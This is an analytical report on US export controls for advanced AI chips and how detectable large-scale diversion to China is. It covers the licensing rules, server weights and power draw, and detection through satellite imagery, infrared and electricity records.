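# How detectable is large-scale diversion of export-controlled AI compute

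## What is controlled, and what counts as diversion and detection

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China anyway, usually through diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid, typically after a sale that looked lawful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity, but the range around that estimate is very wide.

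How much diversion anyone could detect depends partly on technical factors, but also on exactly what the law forbids and what counts as detection.

### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo then assemble most of them into servers, computers that typically hold eight accelerators each. The supply chain ends with the operator of a data center, a building that houses hundreds or thousands of servers.

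*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from a server builder, and others from a reseller supplied by a distributor. There are only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but a great many small resellers worldwide. The firms with the best records therefore tend to be furthest from the chip's end user.

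Legal responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. US export law still applies to the chips abroad, so a foreign reseller who diverts them breaks it just as an American one would. But Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a later resale only if it had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert the chips. Warning signs in an order create a duty to inquire, and a seller cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding finding out. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips past the first foreign owner may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad. This limit matters because every diversion case Epoch AI had found by April 2026 went through middlemen.

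### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with a slower link between chips, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its thresholds to cover those too. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule. It also began to require a license for the H20, and by August had approved sales in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, again for a payment to the government, according to CRS's *Legal Authority for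 Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, added a license requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and introduced controls on the remote use of chips abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, governs what companies may now lawfully sell to China. For chips up to about the level of the H200 or AMD's MI325X, BIS decides each license application on its merits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer as a result and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test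 a sample of each shipment before it leaves the country.

More powerful chips, including the B200 and B300 from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still face a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses a license by default. The same presumption applies to H200s re-exported to China from a third country and to H200s supplied to Chinese-owned companies at sites outside China.

By July 2026, the US had approved far more chip exports to China than had arrived. An EconoTimes article on export licenses (2026) reports that House committee records list licenses for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped. In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).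 By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it announced that it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese import approval. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips already count as exported to China.

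Before 2026, an H200 in a Shanghai data center was hard to explain innocently. Now it could be there under a license, so an investigator would have to check its serial number against licensed sales to tell whether it was diverted. A B200 there still has almost no lawful explanation.

### Counting chips

The export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The legal definition, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out, is:

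TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, the step that dominates AI work. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because data sheets count this step as two operations. The data sheet's figure therefore usually needs to be multiplied only by the bit length. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

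A data-center chip falls under the strictest category of control if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. The January 2026 rule capped case-by-case licenses at a TPP just under 21,000, about 1.3 times the H100's, and also limited memory bandwidth.

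Analysts more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second, so dividing a TPP total by 15,800 gives a good approximation. For example, the November 2026 rule on remote use applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s (95 eight-GPU servers). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies this threshold as a key issue for industry comment.

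H100e measures only speed, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 despite having considerably more memory, which matters for running large models. H100e totals can also differ from chip counts. For the largest alleged diversion, Epoch AI converts about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, into about 141,000 H100e. This implies that each B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e and has a TPP nearly twice the ceiling for China. The chip count is more useful for finding crates or servers, and the H100e total for estimating what a buyer could train.

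"Large-scale" diversion here means about a thousand to several hundred thousand H100e. A thousand H100s would fill about 125 servers. Public cases span that range and go well below it. The smallest in Epoch AI's collection involved a college student with six chips, and it would be unreasonable to design a monitoring system to catch a case that small.

### Smuggling, transfers abroad and remote use

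People often use "chip smuggling" for three different things.

Smuggling proper means bringing the hardware into China without the required license. The chips commonly pass through another country on the way, which is called transshipment. Transshipment is lawful in itself, so a shipment to Singapore or Malaysia is at most a reason to investigate further.

An unlicensed transfer can take place entirely inside a third country, without the servers crossing China's border. For example, a permitted buyer in Malaysia might take delivery and then hand the servers to a Chinese-owned company in the same city. On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance that any buyer with an ultimate parent company in China needs a license, wherever the subsidiary is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap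 to close. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw the document as more of a clarification than a new restriction. Whether the requirement already applied affects any count of past violations, because it bears on whether some earlier purchases by overseas subsidiaries were diversion.

In remote use, a Chinese company rents time on chips over a network, as a cloud customer, and never takes possession of them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to the export rules. Apart from some limits on prohibited end uses and sanctioned customers, the practice was largely lawful until November 2026, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. Morrison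 Foerster caution that the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, so disputes over whether they were lawful may continue.

This distinction determines which checks can work. Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods by whether they test the location of the chips, the identity of the user or the use itself. A location check can expose a server that has been moved to Shenzhen, but it may well miss one that changed hands within Malaysia. To detect that, an investigator has to find out who owns or controls the company that now holds the server. A rented server would pass both the location and ownership checks because its lawful owner keeps it in the declared building. Only the customer records, or some knowledge of the work it is running, would show a problem.

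### Four meanings of "detectable"

A claim that diversion is easy or hard to detect can refer to at least four different achievements.

The weakest form of detection is noticing that chips are missing because two counts disagree. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of some 86,000 in its own checks of the company's sites. The counts don't show where the roughly 50,000 unaccounted for went, and Epoch AI's lower bound for the number diverted in this case is zero.

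Stopping a shipment takes much less information about where the chips end up, but that information has to come early, because even perfect knowledge of the scheme will not bring the servers back once they have left the warehouse and cleared customs.

Locating the chips means identifying the country or, preferably, the building they are in. One proposed method is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends a chip a signed request and uses the response time to calculate an upper bound on the distance between them. A chip in a crate cannot respond, so Avellar and Grunewald expect limited visibility during shipping and storage. Knowing which building the chips are in also does not show who controls them.

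Proving who did it is harder still, because a prosecutor has to tie particular shipments to particular people and show what those people knew. In the largest alleged diversion, US prosecutors in 2026 charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Epoch AI's summary, the indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers going to a front company (a firm that poses as the real buyer). Prosecutors allege that most of those servers went on to China, but they give a specific figure for only $510 million worth, from April and May 2025. These remain allegations. Either the $2.5 billion or the $510 million could reasonably be called the amount of diversion the authorities "detected" in this case.

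These achievements also differ in timing. Analysts of smuggling define the detection rate as the share of diverted chips that authorities or journalists ever learn about, with no time limit. A customs officer has one chance at each shipment, whereas an investigator who identifies a repeat offender can go back through years of invoices, bank transfers and messages. Epoch AI likewise says that detection is easier than interception, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

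Suppose a network plans 20 equal shipments, each with a 5 percent chance of triggering an investigation that stops the traffic and uncovers all earlier shipments. Authorities would intercept 5 percent of the shipments sent, but their chance of detecting the network at some point would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Across many such networks, they would eventually uncover about 44 percent of the shipments sent, nearly nine times the share they intercepted.

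The calculation assumes that the records survive and that they connect one shipment to the next. Both assumptions are more plausible for a company placing orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars than for the small dealers who also supply the Chinese market. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in 2024, many of them offering a few dozen at a time. Catching one would expose little beyond that dealer's stock and customers.

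## How large, heavy and power-hungry diverted hardware is

Many of those small dealers were offering a few dozen AI chips, which fit in about five servers. Boxed for shipping, the servers weigh just under a tonne and take up about four cubic meters.

The published specifications suggest that size and weight do little to stop anyone from moving diverted chips, since smugglers of servers use freight companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that the company's hardware is too large to smuggle easily. Fortune quoted him as saying that its Grace Blackwell system weighs "nearly two tons" and would not fit in a pocket or backpack. Power and heat are a more serious constraint, though mainly for buyers who want thousands of chips in one place.

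### From one chip to a full rack

Nvidia sells its most powerful accelerators mostly in groups of eight, mounted on a circuit board called a baseboard. A board with eight H100s weighs 24 kg, according to Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*. That is 3 kg per chip, including its share of the board and heat sinks. Nvidia lists the B200 version at 32 kg, and each of its chips can draw up to 1,000 watts.

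A server builder adds processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and fans to the GPU baseboard. Nvidia's own H100 server, the DGX H100, is 36 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep. It weighs 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kW, about as much as seven electric space heaters. According to Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, each one ships alone on a pallet, in a cardboard box of about 0.8 cubic meters, with a total weight of 191 kg. Servers from Super Micro, Dell and others differ somewhat in size, but many use the same baseboard.

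Nvidia also sells whole racks. The GB200 NVL72 links 72 liquid-cooled Blackwell chips so that they work as one very large accelerator. The GB300 NVL72 is a later version, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 is the 2026 successor.

The server figures in the table below come from Nvidia. The GB200 rack's weight and power come from TechRadar, and the GB300 rack's power comes from Lenovo. For the newest rack, the Vera Rubin, the power comes from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and the weight, "close to two tons", comes from TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

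| Product | Chips | Weight | Weight per chip | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 130 kg | 16 kg | 10.2 kW | Air |
| B200 server | 8 | 142 kg | 18 kg | 14.3 kW | Air |
| B300 server | 8 | 168 kg | 21 kg | 14.5 kW | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,360 kg | 19 kg | 120 kW | Liquid and air |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | not listed | – | 135 kW (155 kW peak) | About 90% liquid |
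| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | about 1,800 kg | 25 kg | up to 240 kW | Liquid only |

A GB200 rack weighs about as much per chip as B200 servers do. The rack holds 72 chips and weighs 1,360 kg, while nine B200 servers hold the same number and weigh 1,280 kg in total. The rack is more awkward to handle because it is a single tall object.

### Weight, price and power at four scales

The next table converts H100-equivalents (H100e) into physical quantities, on the assumption that all the chips are H100s in eight-chip servers. For 10,000 H100e the arithmetic is:

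- Servers: 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250, each on its own pallet
- Weight: 1,250 × 0.191 tonnes = 239 tonnes
- Freighter loads: 239 ÷ 100 = 2.4
- Price: 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million
- Power: 1,250 × 10.2 kW = 12.8 MW, and × 1.5 for cooling and other overhead = 19 MW

| | 100 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 13 | 125 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| Pallets | 13 | 125 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
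| Packed weight (tonnes) | 2.5 | 24 | 239 | 2,390 |
| Freighter loads | 0.025 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Approximate price | $2.5 million | $25 million | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| Servers' power (MW) | 0.13 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 128 |
| Power with cooling (MW) | 0.2 | 1.9 | 19 | 191 |

The 100 tonnes per flight is a round figure for a large cargo plane and assumes that handlers can stack the boxes. If they cannot, the plane would run out of floor space before reaching its weight limit, and the cargo would need more flights.

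The price of $25,000 per chip comes from two H100 cases in Epoch AI's collection, one of 10,000 chips worth $250 million and one of 5,600 worth $140 million. These are manufacturers' prices, and Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times as high.

To account for cooling, the table uses power usage effectiveness, the standard industry ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 1.52, based on responses from several hundred operators. New buildings routinely achieve 1.3 or better, and a ratio of 1.3 would lower the bottom row by about 13 percent.

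Counting the servers at their maximum power is reasonable because, according to Nvidia's planning guide, they run at or near their peak continuously on AI work. The table leaves out network switches, storage and management servers, which add about 11 percent in Nvidia's reference design for 127 servers.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, equate 10,000 H100e with about 10 MW. That is somewhat below the 12.8 MW in the table, and it leaves out cooling. Someone using a site's electricity supply to estimate how many chips it holds would get 10,000 H100s for a 10 MW site by this rule of thumb, but only about 5,200 on the table's assumptions.

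Newer chips reduce most of these numbers. According to Nvidia's data sheets, a B200 has about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, slightly less than the 2.5 times that Epoch AI's totals imply. The B300 is about as fast as the B200. Nvidia lists a packed weight of 208 kg for the B300 server. Supplying 100,000 H100e with B300s would therefore take about 5,500 servers weighing 1,140 tonnes, less than half the cargo weight in the table. The servers would draw 80 MW before cooling instead of 128 MW.

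### The largest alleged scheme in tonnes and megawatts

The Super Micro case, on Epoch AI's reading, involved about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion, half of them B200s. If the other half had the weight and power of H100s, and each packed server weighed about 200 kg, then:

- Servers: 80,000 ÷ 8 = 10,000
- Weight: 10,000 × 0.2 tonnes = 2,000 tonnes
- Freighter loads: 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20
- Power: 5,000 × 10.2 kW + 5,000 × 14.3 kW = 122.5 MW, and × 1.5 = 184 MW

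Twenty cargo flights spread over 2024 and 2025, the years Epoch AI's case collection covers, come to less than one full plane a month. The busiest alleged period was in April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within three weeks, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. At $250,000 each, the average for the whole scheme, that would be about 2,000 servers, or four planeloads, around the time of Huang's May 2025 remark about pockets and backpacks.

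A single order can be much smaller and still be large-scale diversion by the definition used here. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which one defendant offered to ship a customer's 512 B200s. In eight-chip servers, these would fill 64 pallets and weigh about 13 tonnes. That is an eighth of a planeload, but it supplies nearly 1,200 H100e.

The power demand is far harder to overlook. A company would need about 184 MW, at one site or across several, to operate all 10,000 servers. Even in storage, their boxes would cover about 8,400 square meters in a single layer, more than a soccer field. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that the front company could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying. A seller can check for that mismatch before shipping by asking where the customer's building is and how much electricity it has.

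Smuggled chips often go to many buyers, so the 184 MW may be spread across many sites in China. Epoch AI cites a vendor who told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another who described a single order of 2,000. Three hundred H100s need 38 servers and about 0.6 MW with cooling, and 2,000 need just under 4 MW. If every buyer took 300, about 270 buyers would hold the 80,000 chips. The public record does not show how concentrated the final users are, so the power total is only a weak guide to the size of any one site.

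### In transit and in operation

A packed H100 server is worth about $1,000 per kilogram. Even if air freight cost $10 per kilogram, it would add only 1 percent to the price, so shipping costs would not deter a smuggler. Most of the value is in the baseboard, which is a small part of the server. If the baseboard accounts for three-quarters of the price, it is worth over $6,000 per kilogram.

Diverted servers are hard to detect from the outside. According to Nvidia's planning guide, common carriers deliver the pallets as they would any other computer equipment, and the server is built to the standard width for a data center rack. It emits no heat, noise or signal when switched off. An H200 server looks the same whether or not BIS has licensed it for China, so a customs officer has to rely on documents and serial numbers. Inspecting only the outside of servers in a warehouse is also unreliable.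 In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that thousands of non-working replicas stood in for the real ones.

Once a server is turned on, nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, which the building has to remove for as long as the server is running. Nvidia's minimum airflow for its H100 systems is about 45 cubic meters per minute for each server, and the fans are loud enough that staff need protective equipment. An operator could reduce the heat by running the chips more slowly or less often, but would lose some of the computing capacity that made them worth smuggling.

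Cooling equipment becomes more conspicuous as more servers share a site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. At 1,000, a site typically has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 10,000, it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building and often visible in satellite images.

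### Whether liquid cooling makes diversion harder

So far, the chips that smugglers want have been available outside large liquid-cooled racks, which weakens Huang's argument. Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions lists A100s and H100s in the smaller cases. It puts B200s at half the chips in the Super Micro case and 80 percent of those missing from Megaspeed. According to eWeek, the servers in the three-week rush included B200 and H200 models. All of these chips are available in eight-chip servers, and no entry in Epoch AI's table lists a GB200 or GB300 rack.

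That absence is fairly weak evidence that the racks are hard to divert. Epoch AI's cases stop at the end of 2025, when the racks were still new, and investigations take time to become public. The chip descriptions are also imprecise. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed covered both "servers and racks", so Megaspeed may have had some rack-scale systems, and the public figures do not rule out that some of the missing chips were in them.

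Buyers can still get air-cooled Blackwell chips. Super Micro sells an air-cooled rack design with four eight-chip B300 servers, and Nvidia advertises its own B300 server as "easy to integrate into any modern data center".

The advertisement is somewhat generous, since a global survey by Donnellan and colleagues found that the most common rack still draws only 4 to 5 kW, less than half of what one H100 server needs. In 76 percent of data centers, no rack reaches 30 kW, so these facilities could not run the usual four H100 servers per rack, which need 40.8 kW, without new equipment. But racks of 8 to 15 kW are typical in about a quarter of facilities, and these can power one H100, B200 or B300 server each. Chinese data centers may differ from the global figures.

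An operator with weak cooling can spread the servers across more racks and floor space. Nvidia's planning guide shows 32 H100 servers in 8, 16 or 32 racks, with the same total draw of 326 kW. At one server per rack, 1,000 H100e would fill 125 racks, instead of 32 racks with up to four servers each. Nvidia's design limits the InfiniBand cables that connect the servers to 50 meters, so spreading out is a bigger problem for someone training one large model than for someone running many small, separate jobs. Even so, an ordinary data center with enough spare power can host diverted air-cooled servers.

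The 72-chip racks are much more demanding. A GB300 rack draws as much power as 17 average racks in data centers outside the high-density group, where Donnellan and colleagues report an average of 7.8 kW per rack. Lenovo's version needs 59 to 177 liters of coolant per minute, depending on the coolant's temperature, and a coolant distribution unit, which houses the pump and heat exchanger for the liquid loop. The 18 compute trays, with four chips each, get their power and coolant from the rack, so a buyer can't simply slot them into ordinary shelves.

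A site doesn't necessarily need its own water supply, though. Super Micro (2025) offers units for the GB200 rack that transfer heat from the liquid coolant to the surrounding air, for buildings without cooling towers or water. The building must still deliver over 100 kW to each rack and remove the heat, but a competent operator could prepare a room for a few racks without building a new cooling plant.

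Nvidia's Rubin generation requires liquid cooling. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the systems as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans, whereas the earlier racks used liquid for the main chips and air for the rest. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8* also lists direct liquid cooling for the smaller, eight-chip Rubin server. According to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server maker's buying guide, that server draws about 24 kW and has no air-cooled version. Anyone diverting Rubin chips will therefore need a customer with liquid cooling, which excludes many of the small buyers who can use an H100 server today. The change does not affect the Hopper and Blackwell servers already in circulation.

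Rubin chips also do far more computing for their weight and power, which helps smugglers. Nvidia rates each chip at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, almost nine times the H100's speed, so one rack supplies about 640 H100e. Supplying 100,000 H100e would take about 160 racks weighing under 300 tonnes, or three planeloads instead of 24. At GIGABYTE's maximum of 240 kW per rack, they would draw 38 MW before cooling. Nvidia's plan for a 100 MW site with 40,000 chips implies a lower total of about 28 MW. The same capacity in H100s takes 191 MW, so one fairly modest liquid-cooled site could replace a very large H100 data center.

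## Finding data centers from satellites, heat and electricity use

Observers outside a data center can look for signs of its power use, its heat and its cooling equipment, much of which is outdoors. Most research on how to do this aims to help police a possible treaty limiting AI development, rather than to detect diverted compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews ten methods and puts those that need little or no access to the suspect country in a separate category.

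Finding a secret data center would probably reveal a violation in a treaty inspection, but it may not in an export control investigation, because data centers are legal in China and many run Chinese chips or chips that Nvidia sold there lawfully.

### Visible imagery

Satellite images can show a data center under construction, its electrical substation and its cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate this method as highly feasible within a year. But they doubt that it can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, and think it may confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. They suggest that cooling may be the key difference.

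Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that cooling equipment makes data centers mostly detectable down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e by their rule of thumb, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

One proposed sign of an AI data center is a cooling tower beside a small building. Cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporating water and make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. AI servers use so much power in so little space that a 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square meters. In a US government survey, 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The sign is weaker when the chips share a large building, such as a factory or hospital, where a tower would be much less surprising.

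The air-cooled chillers typical of a 1,000 H100e site are less distinctive. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings account for 19 percent of commercial floor space, so chillers are common on larger buildings. The packaged air conditioners that can cool 100 H100e are on 43 percent of commercial buildings.

The amount of cooling equipment depends on heat, so the threshold is set by power in megawatts, and newer chips fit more H100e below it. Excluding power for cooling, and at the maximum draw that manufacturers list, 10 MW can run about 7,800 H100s, B300s equivalent to 12,500 H100s, or Rubin chips equivalent to about 26,000.

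Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from more angles than satellites can, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building. Flying them also requires access to the airspace, which China would not give to American investigators.

### The test behind the 10 MW threshold

The 10 MW figure is based solely on a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer released as software in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed the only four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

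Four misses are very little evidence about small sites. A classifier that could recognize 40 percent of them would miss four in a row about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are consistent with a cutoff anywhere in that range. The economics of cooling towers are a better reason than the four misses to expect a change around 5 to 10 MW.

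The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites they tested. If there were ten, a classifier that recognizes only three-quarters of such sites would still find all ten about once in 18 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report a false alarm rate, which anyone searching a whole country would need.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on a single analysis. They argue that this analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or by intelligence agencies. That seems right, but 10 MW is then only a rough guide to what open research can detect, and larger sites could still be missed.

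### Infrared

An infrared camera measures how warm surfaces are, so it can show whether a site is running. A 10 MW site in a 2,000-square-meter building gives off 5,000 watts of heat per square meter, about five times the strength of midday sunlight. But most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, and the camera mainly detects the warm roof and equipment.

Heat readings at different times of day can also help. Scher and Thiergart note that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center compared a data center with nearby buildings to separate its own heat from the warmth of its surroundings. This comparison works best when the investigator already knows which building to study.

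Resolution used to be a serious problem. The Landsat 8 satellite's thermal images have a resolution of about 100 meters, while a square building of 2,000 square meters is only 45 meters across. Newer commercial satellites have much finer resolution. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters (SatVu, 2025). According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company said the image showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active.

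The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine. Its machines do a different job from AI chips, but they also turn large amounts of electricity into heat day and night. The picture is good evidence that infrared can distinguish a busy site from an idle one, but it gives no reason to think infrared can distinguish an AI data center from a bitcoin mine, let alone an H100 from a Chinese accelerator. Rockdale was also a very large site whose location was publicly known.

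### Electricity records

A utility's records can reveal a building that draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but the power use of a data center running AI work barely changes.

Many other electricity customers also have a flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals among those that can resemble a 10 MW data center. They also cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. A 1 MW data center could be mistaken for a cold-storage warehouse or a large hotel. The United States has millions of customers about the size of a 0.1 MW data center.

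Access to electricity records varies by country. In Malaysia or Singapore, a cooperative government could ask utilities for a list of large, steady customers and compare it with the data centers it knows about. In China, state-owned companies run the grid, and Washington cannot expect them to report on Chinese AI companies. The records may also omit electricity that a site generates itself.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably too optimistic in treating imagery and power records as independent checks, which would make the combination much stronger than either alone. A factory that runs all night may have both cooling towers and a flat electricity load, so it could easily trigger a false alarm on both.

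### Permits and the catalogue of known sites

Epoch AI has compiled the most detailed public catalogue of large AI data centers. Its researchers begin with news reports, company documents and existing databases, then use permits and satellite images to work out what is at each site.

Epoch AI studied Google Omaha, a site in Nebraska, by combining satellite images with regulatory filings and a model that estimates power from the cooling equipment. It estimates that the computers there use 237 MW and have the computing capacity of about 199,000 H100 equivalents. TechSpot reports that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, but even that would be accurate enough to tell a giant site from an ordinary one.

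The catalogue covers only a small part of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites housing about 3 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. Imagery could find more, since Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of AI computing.

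Epoch AI had much more success tracing ownership. It matched 15.7 million of the same 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Business records seem considerably better than photographs for finding out who has chips, at least for the large American companies that own most of them.

Permits and announcements can also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the public record with images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies between company announcements and what the images showed. An image taken on a known date can show that a building was unfinished when its owner was supposedly filling it with servers, which would be a good reason to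 question the server order.

Suppliers are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that the companies selling them have records. These records could expose a large new site in a friendly country, but Chinese suppliers make much of the equipment that a Chinese site would need.

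### How many buildings searchers would have to check

Even an accurate search produces many false leads when its target is rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (70 percent confidence interval). The estimate is probably an undercount because it left out many Chinese sites and ones that companies run for themselves.

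Suppose that 1,000 such data centers stand among a million large buildings. A classifier recognizes every one of them, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. The million buildings and the 1 percent are invented, but they show the problem:

- Data centers flagged: 1,000
- Other buildings flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of flagged buildings that are data centers: 1,000 ÷ 10,990 = 9 percent

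Analysts could remove most of the false alarms by looking at the images, but they still wouldn't know which of the 1,000 real data centers held diverted chips.

The table shows what searchers would face if all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate were in sites of the same size. The power figures assume H100s and include cooling, as in the earlier calculations. The data center counts are worldwide, and the lower count includes only data centers of at least 1 MW.

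| | Sites of 10,000 H100e | Sites of 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Sites holding diverted chips | 66 | 660 |
| Power per site | 19 MW | 1.9 MW |
| Likely cooling | Towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers |
| Data centers of that size or larger | 335 to 1,325 | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| Share holding diverted chips | 5 to 20 percent | 2 to 50 percent |

A list of 66 large sites would be long but manageable for investigators. A data center picked at random would have a fair chance, between 5 and 20 percent, of containing diverted chips, and the chance would be higher in a search limited to China. Satellites would probably miss most of the 660 smaller sites. Counts of small data centers are also poor, as the wide range in the last row shows.

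The real distribution is probably a mix of large and small sites. If every site held only 300 H100s, the size of some reported orders, the same total would fill 2,200 sites. No outside method described here could find more than a small fraction of them.

### Hidden, underground and underwater sites

The estimates so far assume that the operator has not tried to hide the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

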